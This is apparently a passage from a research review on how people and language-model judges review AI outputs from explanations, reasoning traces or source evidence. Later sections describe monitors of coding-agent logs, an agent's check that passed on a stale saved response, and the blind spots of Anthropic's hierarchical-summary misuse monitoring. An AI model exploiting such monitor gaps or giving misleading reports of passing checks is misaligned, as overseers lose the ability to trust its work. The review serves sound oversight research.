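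Real reviewers may do worse than these judges did. The judges knew that their adviser had a 50% chance of being wrong, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer whose system is right 95% of the time will probably be less suspicious and let more errors through. The judges also saw the rival answer and, in many sessions, could ask questions. However, advisers with the wrong answer were trying to mislead them, which most automated systems don't do. That difference may not matter much if the software selects only evidence that supports its own answer, since the reviewer is missing the same facts either way.

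Confidence is a poor guide to which cases to escalate when there is only one adviser. Michael and colleagues asked judges for the probability *p* that they gave to the correct answer, and scored them by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at once and leaves scores −1. Someone who is 90% sure loses only 0.15 points if they are right, but 3.32 if they are wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 with a single human adviser, so with the single adviser they would have done better to declare ignorance and go home. About 0.2 of that loss was the charge for time. Even without it, judges who were right 74% of the time scored no better than people who knew nothing, because they were too confident when they were wrong.

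In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, confidence was useful. Judgments made with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. An organisation could send the remaining third for full review.

Pooling several people's judgments of the same account also improves accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that it helped human judges in every arrangement, and raised their accuracy in debates from 88% to as high as 98%. A second reader may notice a clue that the first one missed, but can't notice evidence that the account leaves out. The system would have to supply that evidence, for instance by also making the best case for the opposite answer, or someone would have to read the original text.

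## Fact-checkers with an explanation, the evidence, or both

To counter one-sided explanations, fact-checking experiments have tried both adding an argument for the opposite answer and letting people read the source. Participants see a claim, such as one about how many moons Neptune has, and decide whether it is true. Researchers may also show them a language model's explanation, the documents that bear on the claim, or both. The documents correspond to the case under review, so people who get only the explanation are doing something close to explanation-only review. The claims have known answers, so researchers can count the mistakes.

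### Faster, but worse than no help at catching errors

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true, and half were false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool people. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, about 1,900 words in total, that a search tool had picked. The third saw the claims with a short explanation that ChatGPT had generated from the same paragraphs, including a verdict of true or false. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the fifth saw two explanations, one for each answer.

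ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The catch rate in the table is how often people reached the right answer when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, including people in groups that never saw the verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy | Minutes per claim | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | – | 49% | 39% | 10 points |
| Passages | 73% | 2.5 | 54% | 21% | 33 points |
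| Explanation | 74% | 1.0 | 35% | 13% | 22 points |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 2.7 | 43% | 13% | 30 points |
| Explanation for each answer | about 69% | – | 56% | 27% | 29 points |

The two approximate figures come from weighting each group's results on right and wrong verdicts by how common those verdicts were.

People who read only ChatGPT's explanation matched the accuracy of people who read the evidence passages, in 40% of the time. But on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so a manager couldn't have used review times to find the doubtful cases. No group clearly beat the 78% accuracy that an organisation would get by accepting every verdict without review.

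When people did catch an error from the explanation alone, they most often (41% of the time) noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as "false" the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often than this one, a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023, so readers would have fewer clues of this kind.

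### Why adding the passages brought no clear gain

People who had both the passages and the explanation did read the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, and when they overruled a wrong explanation, they usually cited something in the passages as the reason. Yet their catch rate was only 8 points higher than with the explanation alone, a difference that could be due to chance, and their false alarm rate was the same.

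One reason is that ChatGPT had written its explanations from the same ten paragraphs that participants could read, so a gap in the paragraphs also affected the explanations. For 18.5% of the claims, the search tool had missed some of the evidence. ChatGPT was right on only 68% of those claims, compared with 80% of the others. A participant who checked a doubtful explanation of one of these claims against the paragraphs would not find the missing evidence there either.

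The verdict may also have influenced how people read the passages. Those who had the passages without a verdict caught 54% of the errors, 11 percentage points more than those who had both. This difference is uncertain too. Each person saw only four or five wrong explanations, or about 70 judgments per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain from adding the passages.

Explanations for and against each claim raised the catch rate to 56% but doubled the false alarm rate. ChatGPT was good at defending wrong answers. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time with 2,326 wins. The explanation in favour repeated that he ranked third, and the explanation against put him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, but a participant who couldn't see it had no way to tell which was right. The second explanation did at least show that the ranking was disputed.

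### When people could not open the article

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran an experiment closer to office work. A language model had filled in a table of facts from three news articles about threatened animals, including each study's location and main finding. The researchers replaced about 30% of the entries with plausible wrong ones, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. They asked 162 members of the public to mark each entry correct or incorrect.

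A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third got only the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and the rest got only an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the entry. Irons and colleagues report accuracy and the share of entries that people accepted. Since 30% of the entries were wrong, those two figures imply the catch and false alarm rates below.

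| View | Seconds per entry | Accuracy | Accepted | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 65 points |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 65 points |
| Explanation only | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% | 39 points |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the explanation group caught a significantly smaller share of the wrong entries. Its participants accepted nearly all the correct entries and most of the wrong ones, and they were as confident as everyone else. The true effect of a one-sided explanation may be worse, because the researchers kept some explanations in which the model explained why an entry was wrong instead of justifying it.

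For every 1,000 entries, the explanation would save about 340 minutes compared with the full article, but about 100 more errors would get through. By Lijo's break-even calculation, this is worthwhile only if a missed error does less harm than about three and a half minutes of extra work. The explanation group would also wrongly reject about 50 fewer correct entries, and counting these raises the figure to about seven minutes. Compared with the article, the passages would save about 210 minutes and let through about 20 fewer errors, but they would produce nearly 50 more false alarms.

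The explanation also would not have worked well as a first step before a full review. If 5% of decisions were wrong, the earlier formula would require a discrimination of 58 points at these speeds, but the explanation group had 39. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the requirement would be 42 points, and people with only the explanation had 22. The judges who worked from arguments about a story needed only 19 points, because reading the story would have taken 20 minutes. When a full review takes less than a minute, a short view can save little time, so it has to discriminate very well to be worth using.

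People were about equally accurate with all three views when checking single facts, such as a location, but the explanation group was less accurate on lists and summaries, such as the threats an animal faces. To check a summary properly, a reader has to know what else is in the article.

### Excerpts without a verdict

The passages and the explanations differed in length and wording, as well as in whether they came with a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested some of these differences separately. They paid online raters to check sentences written by the company's chatbot. All the raters could search the web, and some also saw parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

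Showing raters search results with quotations copied from web pages raised their accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. They caught 64% of the fact-checker's errors, compared with 62% for raters without help, and their false alarm rate fell from 29% to 21%. When Jain and colleagues added the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, the false alarm rate fell further, to 14%, but raters caught significantly fewer errors than without help. Showing two complete outputs, one for each verdict, didn't improve accuracy. Raters may have ignored them because this display was by far the longest.

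Raters who saw only quotations had to work out the verdict themselves, while those who saw a written verdict could simply accept it. But every rater could also search the web, so the result is good evidence for showing reviewers excerpts and weaker evidence for removing their access to the rest of the file.

### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of letting reviewers see the evidence on request. Each of 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could open to see the evidence. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, much as a reviewer decides whether to accept a decision or escalate it.

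One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The first box showed that the claim came from a shortened quotation. In the full version, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The model correctly judged the claim false, though its stated certainty was only 31%.

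Some participants got an explanation of the verdict, and others got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The control group got only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage.

| Group | Opened all the evidence | Followed wrong advice | Followed correct advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 35.5% | 72.8% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 39.5% | 76.1% | 37 points |
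| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 32.1% | 71.4% | 39 points |
| Everyone | 64% | 35.7% | 73.4% | 38 points |

With an explanation on the screen, far fewer people opened all the evidence, yet they told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as the control group did. But every group had the evidence, and only three of the 208 people never opened any of it. Anyone who found an explanation odd could check it, and several participants wrote that they had spotted the AI's mistakes by comparing the explanation with the evidence. Because the experiment didn't test explanations without evidence, it can't show whether they could replace some of the reading. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where the article was missing, the catch rate fell by about 33 points.

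Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), makes the same point about the design. Sun was one of the researchers and the thesis reprints the experiment, so it isn't an independent result. It also compares the claims on which participants said they had used the evidence with those on which they said they hadn't. They followed the AI's advice 50% of the time in the first group and 64% in the second. A perfect reviewer would also have followed it 50% of the time, because half the advice was wrong, but these participants didn't always follow the correct advice.

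### Five people thinking aloud

Before the main experiment, Warren and colleagues watched five people try the task while describing their thoughts. The participants had backgrounds in physics, international relations, computer science, translation and sustainability. At that stage, they only had to judge whether each claim was true or false, and they had no time limit. After three sessions, the researchers noticed that people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, because they had plenty of time to read the source and didn't need a summary of it.

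The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction, and added the five-minute limit. The last two participants paid more attention to the AI. These changes made sense for a study of explanations, but the main experiment therefore partly reflects a deliberate push towards the AI's output. The wording of a question on a review screen can apparently affect what reviewers read. Asking an analyst "Do you agree with the system?" instead of "Is this payment fraudulent?" directs them to the explanation rather than the record.

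The five also wanted to know who had written the evidence. Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names to avoid triggering people's prejudices, and described all the documents as reasonably reliable. In the main experiment, some participants tried to guess the sources anyway, and treated evidence as more credible if it contained statistics. So even people who read the evidence may judge it by superficial signs.

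### Why so many people looked

In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people followed an AI system's links to its sources, and for health questions only about 7% did. The first explanation they suggest for the higher rate in their own study is that participants could open the evidence beside the claim, without going to another website. The document-search experiment supports this, since people there had a button for the full article and used it for 73% of their judgments.

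Warren and colleagues also suggest that the explanations may have drawn people to the evidence by referring to it, but the control group, which had no such references, opened the most evidence. Fact-checking may also have felt more important than the tasks in earlier studies, although Warren and colleagues note that the low figure for health questions counts against this. Ease of access is the most plausible of the three, but no experiment has compared a box on the screen with a link to the same document.

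Trust played a smaller part. Participants who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice and somewhat less likely to say they had used the evidence (a correlation of −0.29). If the same is true at work, reviewers who trust the system more will be less likely to open the file, even though they have more need to check it because they tend to follow the system's advice.

### What a choice to look can hide

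It is hard to tell from such data how looking at the evidence affects people. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this difficulty, though it tested AI fact checks rather than evidence. Participants saw true and false political headlines. The AI correctly identified 90% of the false ones, yet its fact checks didn't significantly improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false, whereas fact checks written by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when the AI had labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when the AI was unsure.

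Some participants could choose whether to see the AI's check. According to the paper's 2023 preprint, when the AI had correctly labelled a headline false, people who chose to see the check believed the headline 29 percentage points more often than people who didn't. A likely reason is that people asked for a check on headlines they already half believed, since a correct warning is unlikely to have made a false headline so much more convincing. If so, the difference comes from who looked and when, and is weak evidence about the effect of looking. Sun's comparison of 50% and 64% has the same weakness, because people may have turned to the evidence for claims where the AI's advice already seemed doubtful.

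### From crowdworkers to analysts with quotas

Most of these participants knew little about what they were checking. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had accepted a wrong verdict often wrote that they did so because the explanation looked convincing or because they knew nothing about the topic. An experienced analyst knows more and should catch more implausible statements. Irons and colleagues also think professionals who care about the quality of their data may be slower to accept an explanation.

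Skill doesn't remove the problem, though. Bono's phishing analysts were professionals who could open the email's files with one click, yet they missed the planted email 46% of the time when they saw a false verdict. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters' accuracy without help rose with practice from 75.1% to 82.7% over the whole set of sentences. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, the quotations then stopped helping, and a display that included the AI's verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than having no help. Skilled reviewers may therefore gain less accuracy from such a display and risk losing more.

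Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on the cases the AI got wrong than those who had no help.

None of these experiments set a quota. Warren and colleagues paid a flat £4.50, and the average session lasted 30 minutes, or nearly four minutes per claim including the questionnaires. The fraud analysts in the earlier experiments took about a minute per payment. Opening two documents takes little time when there are only eight claims to judge, but an analyst with a queue of several hundred alerts falls further behind with each file they open. The 83% is therefore probably close to the most an organisation could hope for. The drop to about 56% when an explanation appeared seems more likely to carry over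 to paid work, since someone in a hurry has even more reason to stop at an explanation that seems sufficient.

The participants also had more reason to check the AI's answers than most analysts do, because the AI was wrong about 22% of the time in one experiment, 30% in another and 50% in a third.

An organisation can easily log how often its analysts open the full file. To measure how much opening the file helps, the organisation would have to show it from the start in some randomly chosen cases, then compare the errors analysts catch in those cases with the errors they catch when they have to click to see it.

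## Judging AI answers and AI agents' work from reasoning and summaries

An analyst who opens a payment record can usually understand it. Some work by AI systems is harder to review, because the reviewer lacks the knowledge to check an answer or because an AI agent's log would take hours to read. The reviewer then has to rely on the system's account of its work, even if nobody has hidden anything.

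### Science problems too hard to check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could see each problem, but most could not have solved it. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

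There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace of the model that produced the answer (DeepSeek R1), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the problem | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
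| Answer and summary of the trace | 56.2% | 49% | 34% | 15 points |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 58.3% | 42% | 26% | 16 points |
| Answer and full trace | 60.4% | 46% | 25% | 21 points |
| Answer and two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 53% | 32% | 21 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did. With the trace, people accepted 75% of the right answers instead of 60%, while they accepted 54% of the wrong answers with or without it. Only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers, to 58%. The trace results don't fit the paper's conclusions that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell them apart.

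The other published figures allow a check on these rates. Because half the answers were wrong,

share of wrong answers accepted = 2 × (share of all answers accepted) − (share of right answers accepted).

This gives about 54% for the answer alone, 57% for the one-sided explanation, 53% for the trace, 52% for the summary and 47% for the two-sided explanation. Each is within 1.5 points of the rate the researchers report. Their own measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group given no explanation.

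The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups' catch rates is about 7 percentage points. The two-sided explanation raised the catch rate by 7 points over the answer alone, which could easily be chance. The researchers would have needed about 185 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The best-supported effect is the fall in false alarms, from 40% to about 25% (about two standard errors), among people who saw the trace or the one-sided explanation.

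Participants were right more often when they found the trace unhelpful. In those cases they accepted only 36% of the answers and were right 67% of the time. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% and were right 56% of the time. A trace that makes no sense to the reader may be a good reason to escalate, but one that seems to make sense is weak evidence that the answer is right.

The researchers expected a session to take about 20 minutes, or at most two and a half minutes per problem. If 5% of answers are wrong and discrimination is 21 points, then by the formula from the worked example, this is a useful first step only if a full check takes more than about 13 minutes.

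### What the argument against an answer adds

One problem was to evaluate an integral, and the AI's answer was right. The model that wrote the two-sided explanation still had to argue against the answer, so it listed mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of ½, but didn't find any in the solution. A reader who follows the mathematics may notice that the objections are hypothetical and trust the answer more, while other readers see only one paragraph in favour and one against.

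In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, adding the opposite argument raised the catch rate by 21 points and the false alarm rate by 14. Here, the increases were 11 and 6 points. In both experiments, the second argument mostly made people more suspicious of every answer, and the gap between the two rates grew by only 5 to 7 points. Debates between two advisers about a story worked better, but those advisers could quote evidence the judge had not seen.

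### Finding the faulty step

A reasoning trace can be more useful when the reader can check its steps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted one error in some traces and asked 50 people to find it. They presented the reasoning in six formats. Participants could see the full problems, which included school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions with supporting text.

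Participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time when the model used plain step-by-step reasoning, 90.5% when it broke the problem into smaller questions, and only 57.1% when it wrote a plan and then carried it out, although they liked that last format best. They wrongly saw errors in 20.8% of the correct traces that used smaller questions, compared with 7.7% for plain reasoning.

The false-alarm figures probably represent five mistaken reports against one or two, since each format received at most 50 judgments. The gap in finding the faulty step is harder to attribute to chance, but some planted errors may have been easier to spot than others. Still, the study gives an organisation a reason not to choose a format based on reviewers' stated preferences.

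### When the reviewer is another model

Organisations also use language models to check the work of other models, and researchers can test these reviewers on thousands of judgments. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The judges saw each question and answer, with or without Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and had no sources to consult. The published error figures are shares of all answers, so the table converts them into catch rates and false alarm rates for four of the judges.

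| Judge | Catch rate, answer only | Catch rate, with reasoning | False alarm rate, answer only | False alarm rate, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

The weakest of these judges accepted nearly every answer once it had the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many more answers than before, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but its discrimination between right and wrong answers fell from 62 to 48 points. Its accuracy rose only because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers of both kinds made it correct more often. On a system that is usually right, the same change would lower accuracy.

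How well the reasoning was written also affected the verdicts. When Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as one about the Earth's orbit, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the answers and reasoning, reading the reasoning made every judge more likely to accept wrong answers.

Models behave differently when they have evidence to check. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models audited restaurant recommendations. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The wrong recommendation was too expensive, and a customer had complained of an "$80 substandard meal for two" in one of the reviews on the screen.

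The recommendation came with a "procedural trace", an account of the steps that the assistant had supposedly taken. The researchers wrote four versions, ranging from no trace to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the restaurant failed. The models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations with every version, but longer traces made them reject more of the right ones. When the reviews carried no restaurant names, these false alarms rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one.

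About 60% of these false alarms included an objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Adding restaurant names eliminated that objection and reduced false alarms, but three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the trace grew longer. The other two, both versions of Claude Opus, were much steadier. The worst-affected model's confidence scores didn't help identify its mistakes, averaging 94.4 out of 100 for false alarms and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

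Chen, Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a change in how readily the models flagged errors (their criterion), with no loss in their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones (their sensitivity). The estimate of sensitivity is imprecise because the models caught nearly every error. The practical downside is clearer. When half the recommendations were wrong, including the detailed trace was worthwhile only if a missed error was about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 5% were wrong, the same rates of misses and false alarms would raise that figure to about 285.

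The evidence on the screen probably explains much of the difference between these two experiments, although the models, tasks and traces also differed. Without sources, a weak judge has to rely mostly on how convincing the reasoning looks, and so does a person in explanation-only review.

### Tying statements to records

An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, leaves a much longer record than a single answer. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used logs from real coding sessions, which averaged about 54,000 tokens, or very roughly 40,000 words. At 250 words per minute, a log of that length would take more than two and a half hours to read.

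The researchers designed a method that organises such a log so that another language model, the monitor, can find the decisions that a user ought to check:

1. Software splits the log into small records, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a command with its result. Each record keeps an identifier and its place in the log.
2. The software groups the records of each activity under three headings: what the user asked for, what the agent did and how the agent replied.
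3. It then groups activities that belong to the same task and links related groups.
4. The monitor reads the organised records, describes the decisions that need checking and cites the records that support each finding.

Ordinary code carries out the first three steps, so no language model can misdescribe the log before the monitor reads it. The user can follow a citation to the original record instead of relying on the monitor's description. The method works similarly on code that an agent has written.

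Sun and colleagues tested eight models on three sets of 100 tasks. In "SpecGAP", they deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor had to notice important choices in the code that the documentation no longer specified. In "SilentSwap", they changed five behaviours in the code without making any existing test fail. For example, one change made the code score answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match. In "FeedbackTrace", the monitor had to find a decision that a real user later objected to, without seeing the objection.

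The table gives average scores across the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each task set has its own scoring rules, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task set | Identified the issue, original material | Identified the issue, organised records | Found the evidence, original material | Found the evidence, organised records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
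| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Organising the records helped the monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it, most clearly in SilentSwap. Even with organised records, the monitors cited at least one of the right records in only 56% of the real coding sessions. A user who opened just the cited records would have missed all the relevant ones in the other 44%.

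Long logs remained the hardest. Three of the models found a relevant record in 67% of the shortest third of the logs and 42% of the longest third. With organised records, they found a relevant record in 53% of the longest third.

The researchers also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on known problems. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service had passed, but the records contained only a saved response from an earlier request. A user who read only that the checks had passed, which was true, would have had no reason to doubt the connection. Codex disclosed the problem in all five cases with the method and in none without it. Five selected cases can't show how often the method would raise false alarms in ordinary use, and the benchmark scores describe language models, so the time people would save is unknown.

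A citation makes it easy to catch a misread fact, but it is no help with a fact that the monitor left out.

### Searches that find nothing

An agent can also leave out a fact because it never found it. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 investigated 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before dismissing each alert or escalating it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the investigation, and with each one the model dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

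Many of these mistakes followed searches that returned no records. With ReAct, an approach in which the model chooses each search after seeing the previous result, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records and 30.3% when at least one did. In four of the five approaches, the model dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records.

Across the five approaches, the model dismissed 1,148 alerts without having found any records, and 211 of them (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed after empty searches was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. An empty result would be a good reason to dismiss an alert only if it were more common for harmless alerts than for attacks.

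Suppose an analyst reviews these dismissals from a short explanation that reads "no related activity found". The sentence is accurate, but the analyst can't tell from it whether the network was quiet or the search was badly chosen. Listing the search terms and the period covered would make the explanation more useful, because an experienced analyst might then notice that the model had looked in the wrong place.

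Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate. In one approach, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first approach, the model made most of its changes without any new records, so it was usually just reinterpreting the information it already had.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second looks for objections and a third decides. The third agent can dismiss an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless cause or the search was sufficiently complete. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the earlier approaches. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and the system missed all three alerts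 from another kind of scanning.

On a subset of 300 alerts, removing the agent that raised objections made no significant difference, but removing the separate judge made the results significantly worse. The effect of the objections was too small for the test to measure reliably, as was the effect of the argument against an answer in the science experiment.

The system records the evidence, the proposed decision, the objections and the final ruling. An analyst could review that record instead of the logs, but the researchers measured only the system's own decisions.

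### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic uses a layered form of short review to look for misuse of its AI model Claude. Before it launched a feature in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer, the company found that the feature could help people produce and distribute spam, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. Some misuse can't be detected from a single request. A request to click a button may come from someone testing a website or from a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers, and only the pattern over many requests shows which.

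In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described how the company monitors computer use in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A language model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a second summary of how that person uses the system. In it, the model describes possible harms, assigns a severity level and cites representative interactions.

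The severity level determines which users a human reviewer looks at. The reviewer starts with the second summary. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the original text of the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions. If these confirm the violation, Anthropic may warn or ban the user. This is a kind of case on request, in which a reviewer has to look at the original before accusing anyone.

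Staff compared some of the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether there was harm. At that completeness rate, about four of a user's 200 interactions would have a summary that left out something important. A click farm would still be easy to spot, because the same behaviour would appear in the other 196. But a single dangerous request could be missing from its first summary, and the second summary couldn't restore it.

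Sumers and colleagues found the second-level summaries highly reliable in practice, but they call them harder to evaluate and give no error rate. The reviewer opens the random sample only after a summary has raised suspicion, so the sample protects users whom a misleading summary makes look guilty but doesn't help find misuse that a summary makes look harmless.

Auditing a sample of users the system had not flagged would find some of those cases. But Sumers and colleagues say that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI systems. A small random sample would avoid the problem of scale, though reviewers would still have to read the conversations of people nobody suspects.

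## What analysts say in small interview studies

Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch a mistake, but they seldom record why a reviewer opened one file and skipped another, which interviewers can ask about. Interviews with analysts who saw only a prediction and an explanation are hard to find. The closest study was at a bank whose analysts read a short account of each alert before deciding how far to investigate. In the other studies, people could see the case itself or talked about their tools in general, so their answers are indirect evidence about explanation-only review.

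### Three analysts at a bank

The system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* looks for money mules among the customers of the bank OCBC. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which a team of three analysts can investigate about 100. Each alert comes with the score and a narrative, which a language model writes from the ten factors (out of 280) that moved the score most. The narrative lists red flags, the reasons for them and the factors behind each reason.

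In feedback sessions, the analysts said the narratives helped them judge whether a prediction was plausible before starting a full investigation. They also said the narratives "draw attention to specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". When an alert concerned an account that looked suspicious but had not yet moved much money, they said they could watch the account for a few weeks instead of dismissing the alert.

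Nobody timed the analysts, but the paper reports that they confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old one. The new system added narratives but also replaced fixed rules with a statistical model, so the narratives may not have contributed to the increase. The 89% also depends on the analysts' own verdicts, so it would rise if a persuasive narrative led them to confirm an innocent customer as a mule.

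The developers also had evaluators rate narratives for 20 confirmed mule alerts from 1 to 5. The evaluators did not know which language model had written each narrative. The model that the bank chose scored 4.20 for factual accuracy but 2.90 for completeness, meaning coverage of the signals that an analyst would expect to see. Another model scored 3.30 for completeness but got more facts wrong. Gaps in a narrative do little harm if the alert goes on to a full investigation, but they matter if an analyst drops the alert after reading the narrative.

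### Less data, with the evidence attached

Security analysts often say they have too much data, so they seem to be asking for the short view. In *How do information security workers use host data?*, Bridges, Jannacone and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 security staff at five organisations for about an hour each. They summed up a main theme as "Less Data More Information, Please". One participant complained that "logs go in but nothing comes out". Another said analysts at their organisation had only ten minutes to sort each alert.

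Still, participants didn't want a verdict alone. They said that red, yellow and green security ratings were common but unhelpful, and that multi-page vulnerability reports were no better. One analyst had to fetch network packets by hand to tell whether a certain kind of database alert was real, and guessed that attaching the packets to the alert would save four hours a week.

Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, asked 15 security practitioners what makes a good written report on an alert. Some of them rely on such reports from another team. They wanted a report to state plainly whether the alert is real, how urgent it is and why. They also wanted to know what the affected machine is for. Without this kind of context, one said, "we often cannot clearly determine whether an alert is a false positive". Another complained of reports that only list the addresses that communicated,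 leaving the reader to find out where those systems were and what they did.

Participants also asked for explanations to show how the evidence led to the conclusion, clearly enough for a third party to reproduce the reasoning. An organisation could include all of this, but readers would still need the evidence itself to check the facts.

People agree more easily on what a report should contain than on whether a particular report contains it. Okada and colleagues turned the interview answers into a checklist, and a practitioner and one of the researchers separately applied it to ten real reports. The two agreed on whether a report met the requirement for only a little over 60% of the items.

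The three fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* gave interviews after the experiment. One found that explanations could point to parts of the data worth a closer look. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, which made the work much faster. The third double-checked them and expected to speed up as trust in them grew. The analysts commonly asked for explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments.

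The third analyst's prediction deserves some caution, because the time saved would come from checking less. Checking less would be reasonable if the explanations had proved accurate enough to trust, so a record of their past accuracy would be useful. In the experiment, explanations made these analysts slower without improving their decisions.

### Who looks at the data

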